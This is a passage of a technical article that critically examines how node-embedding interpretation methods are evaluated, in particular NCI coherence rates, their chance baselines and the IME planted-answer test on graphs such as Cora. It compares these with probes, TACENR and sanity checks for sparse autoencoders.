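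Cora has almost ten billion triplets of a query node and two other nodes, so checking them all takes a lot of computation. NCI instead samples a few comparisons per query node and computes two rates.

The first is the clustering coherence rate. For a query node *u*, NCI draws a similar node $v_s$, whose similarity to *u* is at or above an upper threshold, and an "intruder" $v_i$, whose similarity is below a lower one. The pair passes if the intruder is farther away by a sufficient margin:

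$$\Gamma_{\text{clu}} = \frac{1}{|V_h|\,K}\sum_{u\in V_h}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[\,d(u,v_i) - d(u,v_s) \ge c\,\sigma\,\big]$$

$V_h$ is the set of query nodes, *K* is the number of pairs drawn for each, and the bracket equals 1 if the pair passes and 0 if it fails. σ is the standard deviation of the distances between vectors, so multiplying all the vectors by ten doesn't change the result. Lin and colleagues use three pairs per query node and set *c* to 1.64. They put the upper threshold at the 70th percentile of *u*'s similarities and the lower one at the 5th.

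In the six-node graph, σ is about 1.25 and the margin is about 2.04. For node *a* under shortest-path similarity, *b* and *c* can serve as the similar nodes and *e* and *f* as the intruders. The intruders are farther from *a* than the similar nodes by 2.9 to 3.1, so all four pairs pass. Under "same degree", the similar nodes are *b*, *e* and *f*, and the intruders are *c* and *d*. None of these six pairs passes.

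The second rate, smoothness coherence, tests the order among similar nodes. NCI divides the range from the upper threshold to 1 into three equal bands and takes one node from each. If the threshold is 0.4, the three nodes might have similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. The query node passes only if their distances increase in exactly that order:

$$\Gamma_{\text{smo}} = \frac{1}{|V_h|}\sum_{u\in V_h}\mathbf{1}\big[\,d(u,v_1) < d(u,v_2) < d(u,v_3)\,\big]$$

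Distances of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 pass. Distances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9 fail, although two of the three pairs of distances are in the right order.

The NCI score, also called the coherence rate, is the mean of the clustering rate and the smoothness rate. A clustering rate of 0.8 and a smoothness rate of 0.4 give the same score as two rates of 0.6, so both rates are worth reporting. Lin and colleagues introduced the smoothness rate because the order of similar nodes matters for tasks such as link prediction. They report that NCI is more accurate than Kendall's τ in their planted test.

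These rates don't quite match the definition of weak coherence. Neither rate compares equally similar nodes, so NCI doesn't test whether such nodes lie at similar distances. The rates also leave out most nodes between the 5th and 70th percentiles.

A perfectly coherent embedding can also score below 1. Suppose 101 nodes form a path, and each node's vector is its position from 0 to 100. Every triplet then satisfies even the strict conditions for shortest-path similarity. For the middle node, similar nodes are up to 15 steps away and intruders are 49 or 50 steps away. The distances to a similar node 15 steps away and an intruder 50 steps away differ by only 35, which is less than the margin of about 38.8, so this pair fails. About 30% of the middle node's pairs fail. Scores for different relations therefore depend partly on the shape of an ideal embedding and partly on how close the vectors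 come to it.

The printed settings also can't be applied as they stand to some of the seven relations. A Cora paper with four links has a link similarity of 0 with about 2,700 others, so both percentiles are 0, and every paper counts as similar and none as an intruder. The smoothness bands fail too, because the top band would start at 0.67 and no two different nodes can have a link similarity above 0.5. PageRank has a similar problem, because *u*'s similarities add up to 1 and can't fill the upper bands. Lin and colleagues report scores for both relations, so their code must handle these cases in a way the definitions don't describe.

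### What would chance produce?

Some pairs would pass even if the vectors had nothing to do with the relation. Lin and colleagues derive an upper limit on how often this happens for clustering. If the relation has no effect, the distances from *u* to the two nodes are independent draws from the same distribution. Their difference *X* then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 2σ². Cantelli's inequality limits how often any variable can exceed its mean by an amount *t*:

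$$P(X - \mathbb{E}[X] \ge t) \le \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + t^2}$$

Substituting the margin *cσ* for *t* gives

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2 + c^2\sigma^2} = \frac{2}{2 + c^2}$$

At *c* = 1.64, the limit is about 0.43. It is the same for every model, so models can be compared fairly. A clustering rate above 0.43 counts as evidence that the vectors capture the relation.

The inequality holds for any distribution, including very unusual ones, so its limit of 0.43 is much higher than typical chance results. The margin is 1.64/√2, or 1.16, standard deviations of *X*, and if the differences are normally distributed, chance produces a gap that large only 12% of the time. Drawing two of the six-node graph's 15 distances at random also gives about 12%. The difference between two independent draws is symmetric, and if the distances have a single peak, so does the difference. Gauss's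 inequality, which applies to single-peaked distributions, then lowers the limit to about 0.17 without assuming a normal distribution.

A clustering rate of 0.3 would therefore be well above what chance usually produces but still below the limit. A rate under 0.43 is weak evidence that vectors don't capture a relation.

Lin and colleagues have no formula for the smoothness limit, so they estimate it by permutation. They randomly reassign the vectors to the nodes, which preserves the distribution of distances but destroys any connection with the relation. They do this 100 times, compute the smoothness rate each time, fit a normal distribution to the results, and use its 95th percentile as the limit.

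The shuffled rates should average 1/6, or about 0.17, because three nodes with randomly assigned vectors are equally likely to be in any of six orders. This is true for any distribution of distances, as long as there are no ties. The shuffles are useful for estimating how much the rate varies around this average. If every node is a query node and their results are independent, the 95th percentile of the shuffled rates is about 0.22 for Brazil's 131 airports and 0.18 for Cora's 2,708 papers.

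Averaging the two limits for Cora gives a threshold of about 0.30 for the whole score, roughly twice the 0.14 expected by chance if the differences are normally distributed. Using the same 100 shuffles to set the limit for clustering also would make the two halves of the threshold equally strict, without assuming a distribution.

### What distances miss

A coordinate can hardly affect distances because it varies so little, as religious practice did in one version of the concert example, or because there are many other coordinates. Suppose the vectors have 128 independent coordinates, all with the same spread. The first is 1 for bridge nodes and −1 for the others, with equal numbers of each, and the other 127 are unrelated to bridges. A linear probe can identify every bridge node from the first coordinate. But if the other coordinates follow a normal distribution, a node of the same kind as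 *u* is closer to *u* than a node of the other kind only about 54% of the time, against 50% by chance.

Distances between MultiLENS vectors may miss information that the vectors contain. Jin and colleagues found that these distances matched the sociological equivalences no better than those of many other methods, but that MultiLENS did considerably better when they trained classifiers and ran clustering on its vectors. A classifier can give a large weight to a few useful coordinates, while Euclidean distance weights all coordinates equally. This probably explains only part of the improvement, since the clustering algorithm also relies on distances.

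Anyone checking vectors for a sensitive trait should therefore use a probe as well as a coherence rate. A high coherence rate can also mislead, because relations overlap. *Rethinking Graph Contrastive Learning Through Relative Similarity Preservation* (2025) reports that, in 11 real graphs, nodes share a label less often the farther apart they are in the graph. The decline is smooth in graphs where linked nodes tend to be alike and uneven in the others.

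If the left triangle of the six-node graph had one label and the right triangle another, the invented vectors would correctly order all six pairs with different labels, as measured from *a*. They would do so even though they only follow position. Shuffling the vectors can't reveal this, because it breaks their connection to position and to labels at the same time. A better control would compare only nodes with different labels that are equally far from *u* in the graph, so that proximity couldn't decide the order. Cora should have many such pairs, because about a fifth of its links join papers from different research areas. In the six-node graph, the only pairs equally far from *a* are *b*–*c* and *e*–*f*, and each pair shares a label, so this control can't separate label from position.

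## How can an interpretation method be tested against a known answer?

Labels can have a high coherence rate just because they follow position, and the rate doesn't show when this has happened. Measuring how often an interpretation method is wrong requires vectors whose content is known in advance. In their Interpretation Method Evaluation (IME), Lin and colleagues build such vectors from a single relation and check whether a method ranks that relation first. This test is more direct than planting a pattern in the graph. However, the published differences between methods are based on very few rankings, and the proof behind the test covers only some of the relations in it.

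### Why accuracy was rarely measured

A trained model comes with no list of what its vectors contain. For a classifier, researchers can at least compare an interpretation with what an expert would look at, but this assumes that the model relies on the same features. *Augment to Interpret* (2023) calls that a strong assumption and adds that a good interpretation is even harder to define for unsupervised vectors. It therefore uses artificial graphs with planted motifs and scores how well an interpretation picks out the motifs' edges. It argues that accurate classification partly justifies this test, because classification would fail if the vectors held no information about the motifs. That is true, but a model can classify well from part of a motif, as Himmelhuber and colleagues found with the houses in BA-Shapes. The cliques that Piaggesi and colleagues attached to random graphs have the same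 limitation.

Lin and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that earlier work on interpreting node vectors had no quantitative way to check its results. *Evaluating Node Embeddings of Complex Networks* (2021), which they cite, tested its own "divergence score" for embeddings on artificial graphs from a generator called ABCD, to see how the graphs' basic statistics affect the score. But the vectors came from ordinary embedding algorithms, so a surprising score could have been caused by a problem with either the scoring method or the vectors.

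### Building vectors from one relation

IME removes that ambiguity by using no embedding algorithm at all. It starts with the similarity matrix *S* of one relation, which has a row and a column for every node. Eigenvalue decomposition splits this matrix into eigenvectors, the columns of *U*, and eigenvalues, the diagonal entries of Σ, which measure how much each eigenvector contributes:

$$S = U\,\Sigma\,U^\top, \qquad Z = U_{d}\,\Sigma_{d}^{1/2}$$

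The subscript *d* means keeping only the *d* most significant eigenvectors. Each row of *Z* is one node's vector, with *d* numbers.

In the six-node graph, for example, the neighbour-degree similarities are 1 within the groups *a*, *b*, *e*, *f* and *c*, *d*, and 0.95 between the groups. The similarity matrix has only two nonzero eigenvalues, so two-dimensional vectors can reproduce it. These vectors put *a*, *b*, *e* and *f* at one point and *c* and *d* at another, 0.32 away. With *a* as the query node, all ten pairs of other nodes satisfy the strict conditions of relation coherence for neighbour degrees, while only two do for shortest path. A method that counts such pairs would correctly rank neighbour degrees above shortest path.

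The interpretation method receives these vectors and the graph, and scores every relation on the list. IME records the rank of the relation that produced the vectors, then repeats the procedure with each of the other relations. The final accuracy is the mean reciprocal rank,

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i=1}^{|R|}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_i}$$

where *R* is the list of relations. Lin and colleagues illustrate it with three relations and these scores:

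| Relation that built the vectors | Score for relation 1 | Score for relation 2 | Score for relation 3 | Rank of the true relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2 |

The accuracy is (1/2 + 1 + 1/2)/3, or 0.667. The method named the right relation only once in three attempts, so "accuracy" here is not the share of correct answers.

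Even a method that ignores the vectors scores above zero. If it always ranks seven relations in the same order, and each relation is the correct answer once, its accuracy is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/7)/7, or 0.37. With five relations it is 0.46. Ties can inflate the accuracy even more. To rank a relation, the printed algorithm counts only the relations with a strictly higher score, so a method that gives every relation the same score would have a perfect accuracy of 1. Real scores seldom tie exactly, so this probably didn't affect the published results, but anyone reusing the test should give tied relations their average rank.

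### What the three methods scored

Lin and colleagues compared NCI with Kendall's τ and with probing, which they call property classification. They used vectors of 256 numbers for the Brazil graph and 512 for the others. The last column is calculated from the published scores, with error defined as 1 minus accuracy.

| Graph | Property classification | Kendall's τ | NCI | Reduction in error, NCI against τ |
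|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 36% |
| CiteSeer | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 23% |
| Brazil | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 15% |
| USA | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 10% |
| Photo | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 47% |
| Computers | 0.56 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 100% |

Lin and colleagues write in their abstract that NCI reduces the error of the previous best approach by 39% on average. This is the correct mean of the last column, but it depends heavily on the Computers graph, where NCI removes a small error entirely, which counts as a 100% reduction. Without that graph, the mean is 26%. The summed errors are 1.33 for τ and 0.94 for NCI, a reduction of 29%.

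These scores come from a small number of rankings. Lin and colleagues don't mention repeated runs or report how much the scores vary. If each score comes from one run over the seven relations, only certain combinations of ranks can produce it. A score of 0.93 on Cora would mean that NCI identified six relations correctly and ranked the other one second. Kendall's τ would also have identified six, but ranked the other one fourth or fifth. The 36% reduction in error on Cora would then come from the rank of a single relation.

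The same reasoning works for the other graphs. The two airport graphs have no attributes, so apparently only five relations apply to them.

| Graph | Relations tested | Named correctly by τ | Named correctly by NCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| CiteSeer | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Photo | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Computers | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Brazil | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| USA | 5 | 2 or 3 | 3 |
| Total | 38 | 26 or 27 | 29 |

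NCI therefore identifies two or three more relations out of 38 than τ. It also scored higher on all six graphs, which would happen only once in 64 times if the methods were equally good and the graphs independent. But the graphs come in similar pairs (two of citations, two of airports, two of products). NCI also has several settings, such as its percentile thresholds and its margin. Lin and colleagues don't report trying other values or say how they chose these, so it is unclear whether NCI would still score higher with different ones. NCI is probably somewhat better than τ at this test, but we can't tell from these results by how much.

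Property classification did much worse. Its accuracy on Cora was 0.38, almost the same as the 0.37 for a method that ignores the vectors, and its accuracy on Brazil was 0.45, slightly below that method's 0.46. Lin and colleagues say in their introduction that property classification gives an incorrect interpretation up to 50% of the time. This understates the problem, because an accuracy of 0.38 with seven relations is possible only if the method picks the wrong relation more than 70% of the time, however many runs the score averages.

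Lin and colleagues say the probes failed because they neglect the order among very similar nodes. Some relations may also be easier to classify than others. Fewer than 0.2% of the pairs of papers in Cora are linked, so a classifier that always answers "no link" is right more than 99.8% of the time. If relations were scored by plain accuracy, the link relation would rank near the top whatever the vectors contained, and a nearly fixed ranking of relations would produce this kind of failure. The paper doesn't describe how the classifiers worked or how relations between pairs were turned into classification tasks, so the low scores aren't good evidence against probes in general. It would be fairer to score each probe by its gain over a baseline.

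No one appears to have published a replication of any of this. The bibliography dblp lists Lin and colleagues' paper only as a preprint, and Microsoft's page for it names no journal or conference. The code is public, so others could repeat the test with several random seeds and publish the rank of every relation. The ranks would be more useful than the averages because they would show which relations each method confuses.

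### Vectors with fewer dimensions

Vectors used in practice have far fewer dimensions than the graph has nodes. To test how this affects interpretation, Lin and colleagues varied the number of dimensions on the USA graph from 3% to 96% of its 1,190 nodes (about 36 to 1,140 dimensions). They call this percentage the vectors' expressiveness. They report that τ was accurate near full expressiveness, but below about 50% it became less accurate and confused the true relation with relations whose similarities lie in a narrow range. NCI was more accurate than the other two methods when the vectors were less expressive.

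This supports their argument that tolerating small errors helps when vectors are incomplete. However, the evidence comes from one graph, and "accurate" is relative because the accuracy scale of their plot only goes up to about 0.8.

The main results don't follow the same pattern across graphs. On Computers, 512 dimensions are less than 4% of the number of nodes, yet τ scored 0.88 and NCI 1.00. The 256 dimensions given for Brazil may be a misprint, because a graph with 131 nodes has only 131 eigenvectors. If the vectors used every available dimension, Brazil should have been the easiest graph for τ, but it had the lowest score for both τ and NCI. The graphs differ in many other ways, so this doesn't refute the explanation, but something besides missing dimensions must be lowering the scores.

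The percentage of dimensions is also a poor measure of how much of a relation is preserved. In Cora, the neighbour-label relation compares lists of seven numbers, one per research area, so its matrix has at most seven nonzero eigenvalues. Seven dimensions can therefore reproduce it exactly, though the expressiveness is then only 0.3%. The matrix of word similarity between papers can have up to 1,433 nonzero eigenvalues, so 512 dimensions may lose part of that relation, although they are more than enough for the neighbour-label relation.

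A large eigenvalue does not guarantee useful information either. For neighbour degrees in the six-node graph, the two nonzero eigenvalues are 5.86 and 0.14. Keeping only the first dimension retains 98% of their sum but reduces the distance between the two groups of nodes from 0.32 to 0.02. The first dimension mostly reflects the similarity of all the nodes, and the second contains most of the difference between them.

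### Does the proof cover every relation?

IME assumes that the vectors capture the chosen relation better than any other. Lin and colleagues support this with a proof that, when *d* equals the number of nodes, the vectors satisfy relation coherence for every triplet. Multiplying *Z* by its transpose gives back *S*, so the dot product of two vectors equals the similarity of the two nodes. The squared distance is then

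$$d(u,v)^2 = \lVert z_u\rVert^2 + \lVert z_v\rVert^2 - 2\,s(u,v)$$

If every vector has length 1, this equals 2 − 2*s*(*u*, *v*). So more similar nodes are closer, and equally similar nodes are equally far away, as strict relation coherence requires.

The argument is correct under three conditions. *S* has to be symmetric, because the decomposition and the dot product both treat *u* and *v* alike. It can't have negative eigenvalues, because Σ<sup>1/2</sup> contains their square roots. Its diagonal entries have to be equal, because they are the squared lengths of the vectors. The printed proof derives a length of 1 for each vector from *S* = *ZZ*<sup>⊤</sup>, but the lengths are 1 only if every node's similarity to itself is 1. The checks below are not in Lin and colleagues' paper, but they use only its formulas.

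Four of the seven relations meet all three conditions: the cosines between nodes' attributes, neighbours' attributes, neighbours' labels and neighbours' degrees. A cosine is the dot product of two lists scaled to length 1, so real vectors with the right dot products exist. The only exceptions are nodes whose list is all zeros, for which the cosine is undefined.

The link relation fails even on a path of three nodes. Counting themselves, the end nodes have two neighbours and the middle node has three, so the matrix is

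$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/\sqrt{6} & 0 \\ 1/\sqrt{6} & 1/3 & 1/\sqrt{6} \\ 0 & 1/\sqrt{6} & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 1, 1/2 and −1/6, and −1/6 has no real square root. The dot products also show the problem directly. If vectors with these dot products existed, the cosine between the first two would be (1/√6)/√(1/2 × 1/3), which is exactly 1, so they would point in the same direction. The same holds for the second and third, so all three would point in the same direction, but the first and third have a dot product of 0. This contradiction arises in any graph where two unlinked nodes share a neighbour, which includes practically every real network.

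The diagonal of the link matrix is uneven too. A node's similarity to itself is 1/(degree + 1), so it is 1/2 for a node with one edge and 1/101 for a node with 100. Even when there are no negative eigenvalues, unequal vector lengths can put a more similar node farther away. Suppose *u* is at (1, 0), *v* at (0.5, 0.87) and *v′* at (0.4, 0.3). The dot product with *u* is 0.5 for *v* and 0.4 for *v′*, so *v* is more similar to *u*. But *v* is 1.00 away from *u* and *v′* is only 0.67 away, because *v′* has a shorter vector. Scaling all vectors to length 1 would correct the unequal lengths but not a negative eigenvalue. This scaling may be what Lin and colleagues mean when they say that they normalize the vectors before computing clustering coherence.

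The shortest-path relation meets the conditions on some graphs, including the six-node graph, but not on all. It fails, for example, on a graph where two hubs both link to the same three nodes and there are no other edges. The similarity is 1 between a hub and one of the three nodes, 0.5 between the two hubs or between any two of the three nodes, and 1.5 between each node and itself. The matrix of these similarities has an eigenvalue of −0.21. The similarity matrix of a larger graph that contains this pattern also has a negative eigenvalue, as long as no edge joins the two hubs or any two of the three nodes.

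Personalized PageRank isn't always symmetric. In the six-node graph, a random walk that keeps restarting at *a* spends 25% of its time at *c*, but one that keeps restarting at *c* spends 17% of its time at *a*. No set of node vectors can reproduce both numbers as dot products, because the dot product of two vectors is the same in either order.

So the proof covers four of the seven relations on graphs with attributes, and perhaps only two of the five on the airport graphs. NCI and τ both had their lowest accuracy on the airport graphs. Faulty planted answers could be part of the reason, but checking this would require the individual ranks.

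A relation that the proof doesn't cover can still produce suitable vectors. On the three-node path, discarding the dimension with the negative eigenvalue leaves the first node 0.51 from the second and 1.00 from the third, which is the right order. Lin and colleagues don't report in the paper how their code handles negative eigenvalues or an asymmetric matrix. For a small graph, one could count how many triplets satisfy each relation before testing any method. The Brazil graph has about 1.1 million triplets, few enough for an ordinary computer to check.

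### Which methods does the test favour?

Kendall's τ and NCI both score a relation by comparing distances, and IME encodes each relation in the distances. Lin and colleagues' definition of an interpretation method also requires a higher score to mean that the distances reflect the relation more. Probes extract information from the coordinates whether or not it affects distances, so the test evaluates them on something they weren't designed to measure.

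In the six-node graph, vectors built from shortest paths reproduce the similarities exactly, and two nodes have a similarity of 1 only if they share an edge. The vectors therefore contain enough information to reconstruct every edge, and from the edges, every node's degree and PageRank. A sufficiently flexible probe would be correct if it found all of these relations in the vectors, but IME would count it as wrong whenever another relation scored higher than shortest path.

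A test could just as easily favour probes, for example by marking bridge nodes in only one of 128 coordinates. Neither test would show that one method is better in general. NCI's high accuracy in IME is evidence that it measures the information reflected in distances between vectors, but not that it can detect everything the vectors contain.

IME also has no vectors that reflect several relations at once. Lin and colleagues leave them out because they would complicate the evaluation, but trained models usually produce such vectors. Since IME uses only the order of the scores, it doesn't test the chance thresholds that NCI uses to decide whether a relation is present. Feeding random vectors to each method and counting the relations it reports would test these thresholds.

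### When the wrong relation is a fair answer

Relations can overlap so much that no method could separate them. Suppose a graph consists of separate groups of equal size, where every node is linked to all the others in its group and each group has its own label. For any node, link, shortest path, PageRank and neighbour labels then all give the same ranking, with the node's own group first and all other nodes tied behind it. Vectors built from one of these relations are therefore coherent with all four.

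A method that examined every triplet would give the four relations equal scores, which the printed rule counts as success. A method that samples pairs, as NCI does, would rank them in random order, so the true relation's average reciprocal rank among the four would be (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4, or 0.52, even though the method had made no mistake. Relations are seldom identical in practice, but in a graph such as Cora, where linked papers usually share a research area, some of the relations incorrectly ranked first may describe the vectors nearly as well as the true one.

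If shortest path is the true relation and a method ranks it second, the reciprocal rank is 1/2 whether the method puts PageRank or neighbour degrees first, even though PageRank is the smaller error. It would help to report how strongly the relations correlate on each graph, and to penalise methods less for confusing two relations that are nearly the same.

### Other kinds of known answer

Building the vectors directly gives the most certain known answer, but they don't come from a trained model. Researchers have other ways to know part of the answer, and some of these work on trained models.

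| Source of the known answer | What researchers know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors built from one relation | Which relation produced the vectors | The vectors may be unlike those of trained models |
| Pattern planted in the graph | That the pattern is in the input | The model may ignore it or use only part of it |
| Controlled training | Which labels or features the model had to learn from | The model may have learned something else |
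| Human annotation | What people see in each input | Other properties may vary together with the annotated one |
| Edited inputs | What changed between two inputs | An edit to a graph often changes several relations |
| Untrained models or random vectors | That training can't have produced a high score | An untrained graph network does contain some information |

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark based on controlled training that tests 24 measures of how similar two whole sets of representations are. This task differs from detecting a relation, but the measures need similar validation. In one test, Klabunde and colleagues trained some models on correct labels and others on partly or completely random labels. In another, they added a "shortcut" feature that reveals the label to the models' training data, and varied how often it was correct. In both tests, a good measure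 should rate models trained in the same way as more alike than models trained differently. In a third test, it should rate neighbouring layers of one network as more alike than distant ones.

These are some results for GraphSAGE, a graph neural network, on the Flickr graph. The first two columns give the area under the precision–recall curve for telling the groups apart, and the third gives a rank correlation. Higher is better in all three.

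| Measure | Random labels | Shortcut features | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| GULP | 0.42 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| RSM norm difference | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Jaccard similarity of nearest neighbours | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

GULP was perfect at ordering the layers but poor at the other two tests, so anyone who ran only the layer test would have recommended it. No measure was best across the whole benchmark, but those that compare nodes' nearest neighbours did well on graphs. IME is also a single test, so a method's rank in it might not carry over to others. Klabunde and colleagues checked that their models behaved as intended, but they acknowledge that they can't fully control what a model learns.

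The shortcut test would be easy to adapt to NCI. Researchers could give each node a random code, train one GCN in which the code reveals the label and another in which it doesn't, and score the relation "same code" for both. NCI should score the relation higher for the first GCN, at least when nodes with the same label have different codes, because then the label alone couldn't produce the difference.

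### Annotations, edits and untrained models

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector as a list of mostly zero numbers, called latents, in the hope that each will stand for one concept. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched latents to features that people had annotated in photographs, such as the pattern on a bird's belly. To test whether a matched latent followed the feature itself or something that occurs with it, they used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one annotated feature.

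Their score for such edits is

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

The first term is the average change in the latents matched to the added feature, counting 1 for switching on and −1 for switching off. The second is the same average for the removed feature. Suppose a solid belly becomes striped in ten pictures. If the latents for "striped" switch on in six and those for "solid" switch off in five, the score is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1, out of a possible 2.

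The matching and editing scores didn't always agree. For one type of autoencoder trained on the bird pictures, the match with the annotations generally improved as the number of latents grew to 2,048, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. On pictures of everyday scenes, the two scores were almost uncorrelated across autoencoders, or negatively correlated, depending on how the latents were matched. A method that ranks relations correctly by correlation could likewise be wrong about which relation changes the vectors when it is edited.

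Klotz and colleagues also applied each metric to an untrained autoencoder and to random activations. Their own two scores dropped clearly in both tests, and the edit score fell to nearly zero. Of three established metrics, one barely changed on either dataset, another did not change on the bird pictures, and the third was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for trained ones. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that their checks still depend on the quality of the annotations, and they tested only vision models.

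However, editing tests don't always catch meaningless features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions in which either the feature directions or the activation patterns were restricted to random values. The random versions scored 0.73 for causal editing and 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.72 and 0.90 for the trained ones. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different baselines and different editing tests. But an editing score, like any other score, needs a random baseline.

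Korznikov and colleagues also planted known features in artificial data. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of these features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Judged by explained variance alone, the three designs would have looked successful. This result is the best argument for tests like IME, even though IME's first version had faults.

Changing one property at a time is harder in a graph than in a picture. Deleting the bridge between *c* and *d* in the six-node graph changes shortest paths, PageRank and degrees at once. Swapping the ends of two edges changes fewer properties. If edges *a*–*e* and *b*–*f* replace *a*–*b* and *e*–*f*, the distance between *a* and *e* falls from three edges to one, but every node's degree and its neighbours' degrees stay the same. Vectors that reflect proximity should then move closer together for *a* and *e*, while vectors that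 reflect only neighbour degrees shouldn't change. If an interpretation method had given proximity a high score and neighbour degrees a low one, the swap could prove those scores wrong.

Untrained networks are a weaker control for graph neural networks than for sparse autoencoders. Kipf and Welling's GCN with random weights separated the communities of the karate club network, so a method that finds that an untrained GCN's vectors encode proximity between nodes may be correct. Random vectors, or a trained model's vectors assigned to the wrong nodes, are a better control for false alarms.

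## What do these measurements say about real graph models?

After the planted test, Lin and colleagues applied NCI to the vectors of five models on six graphs. Three are graph neural networks that learn without labels by reconstructing the graph: GCN, GAT (which weights neighbours' messages by attention) and DGCN (which separates the spreading of features from the trainable weights so that it can have more layers). The other two, node2vec and FastRP, use only the links. FastRP builds a matrix of similarities between nodes and compresses it, without any training, by multiplying it by a random matrix that is mostly zeros.

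A relation counts as captured if its coherence rate is above a chance baseline, which is the average of the models' upper limits for chance results.

| Relation | Result |
|---|---|
| Link | node2vec did better on Cora, CiteSeer, Photo and Computers, and FastRP beat it on USA and Brazil |
| Shortest path | node2vec did better on Cora, CiteSeer and Computers, DGCN on USA, and FastRP did well on Brazil |
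| PageRank | All five models did about equally well on most graphs |
| Neighbour degrees | No model beat the baseline clearly on Cora or CiteSeer |
| Own attributes, neighbours' attributes, neighbours' labels | GCN, GAT and DGCN did well on most graphs |

Node2vec's results for links and shortest paths fit its training on random walks. The results for attributes aren't surprising either, because only the three graph neural networks receive the attributes as input. The relation for neighbours' attributes is especially easy for a GCN, because the neighbour sum in its first layer is nearly the quantity that the relation compares. A GCN with random weights might therefore score well too, but Lin and colleagues didn't report results for one.

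Lin and colleagues attribute the failure on neighbour degrees to sparse graphs, in which most nodes have few links. But the relation itself may be the problem, because it counts how many neighbours have each exact degree. When nodes have few neighbours, a small difference in degree changes the similarity a great deal. If one paper's two neighbours have degrees 3 and 4, and another's have degrees 2 and 5, the cosine is 0, just as it would be if the second paper's neighbours had degrees 40 and 50. A model that gave the first two papers similar vectors would not score higher for it.

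The strict baseline could also hide a weak result. On Cora, a rate of 0.25 would fall below the threshold of about 0.30 but still be some evidence that the vectors reflect neighbour degrees.

### What TACENR found

Papanikou and Pitoura used TACENR on four real graphs. Lin and colleagues also used two of them, Cora and CiteSeer. PubMed is another citation graph, and PPI links proteins that interact. For each graph, Papanikou and Pitoura explained the vectors of a random 10% of the nodes and averaged each feature's importance.

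| Graph | Most influential features |
|---|---|
| Cora | Degree, the spread of a node's PageRank scores, several words |
| CiteSeer | Neighbours' average degree and average clustering, triangles, clustering coefficient |
| PubMed | Neighbours' average degree and average clustering, several words, sometimes triangles |
| PPI | Attributes of the proteins, triangles, sometimes the spread of PageRank scores |

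Papanikou and Pitoura tested three graph neural networks (GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE) and found that their explanations were very similar on each graph. They conclude that the features that shape the vectors depend more on the graph than on the architecture.

On CiteSeer, the structural features ranked above the words. Papanikou and Pitoura attribute this to the sparse links and the sparse word data. But TACENR gives each of the 3,679 words its own coefficient, so no single word is likely to have much influence, even if the words together matter most. NCI treats all the words as one relation, which may explain its finding that graph neural networks capture attributes well. Adding up the words' contributions to the predicted similarity would make the two results easier to compare.

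The findings for PPI are weak because the regression fits badly. The mean squared error was at most 0.07 on Cora, but on PPI it was 0.24 for node2vec, 0.34 for GCN and 0.86 for GAT. An error of 0.86 corresponds to a typical miss of 0.93 when predicting a similarity that lies between −1 and 1, which is nearly half of the possible range. In another experiment in the same paper, the error for GAT on PPI was 0.42, so the fit also varies a lot between experiments.

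### Does degree matter on Cora or not?

On Cora, NCI found no model that captures neighbour degrees, while TACENR ranked degree among the most influential features. These results are compatible because they concern different properties. TACENR's feature is a paper's own degree. NCI's relation compares the degrees of two papers' neighbours using a cosine, which does not depend on how many neighbours each paper has. A paper whose two neighbours both have degree 3 and a paper whose 20 neighbours all have degree 3 have a similarity of 1, although their own degrees are 2 and 20. Vectors can therefore reflect a paper's own degree without reflecting its neighbours' degrees.

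The CiteSeer results are closer to a real conflict, though both could be right. NCI again found no model that captures neighbour degrees, but TACENR ranked the neighbours' average degree among the top features. Neighbours with degrees 3 and 5 have the same average as neighbours with degrees 4 and 4, but the counts of neighbours with each degree have a cosine of 0. Vectors that reflected only the average would do well in TACENR and could do badly in NCI.

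Importance in a regression also differs from coherence. Suppose the vector of a paper with two links has a similarity of 0.9 to the vectors of heavily cited papers and 0.1 to those of other papers with two links. TACENR's published formula leaves unclear whether its regression uses the other paper's degree. If it does, degree gets a large coefficient because similarity rises with it. But the papers with the same degree are the least similar, so a coherence rate for "similar degree" would be low.

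A feature's importance also depends on which other features are in the regression. TACENR's default list has no direct measure of the distance between two nodes in the graph. When Papanikou and Pitoura added one, 1/(1 + distance), it became one of the most influential features on Cora for every model, and the regression's error fell slightly. It stayed near the top after they added several more features, including counts of four-node cliques and cycles, which had little influence. This agrees with NCI's finding that node2vec captures shortest paths on Cora. It also suggests that some of degree's importance in the first analysis may have come from its correlation with distance.

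The two studies also used different vectors and different versions of the graphs. Papanikou and Pitoura's Cora has 2,485 papers instead of 2,708, and their CiteSeer has 2,120 instead of 3,327, apparently because they kept only the largest connected part of each.

A fair comparison would use the same vectors and properties for both methods. NCI would need two new relations, one for similar degree and one for similar average degree of the neighbours. TACENR would need the gap between two nodes' values for each property, along with the distance between the nodes in the graph. If the methods still disagreed, one could test each on vectors built from degree alone.

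### Correlations from five models

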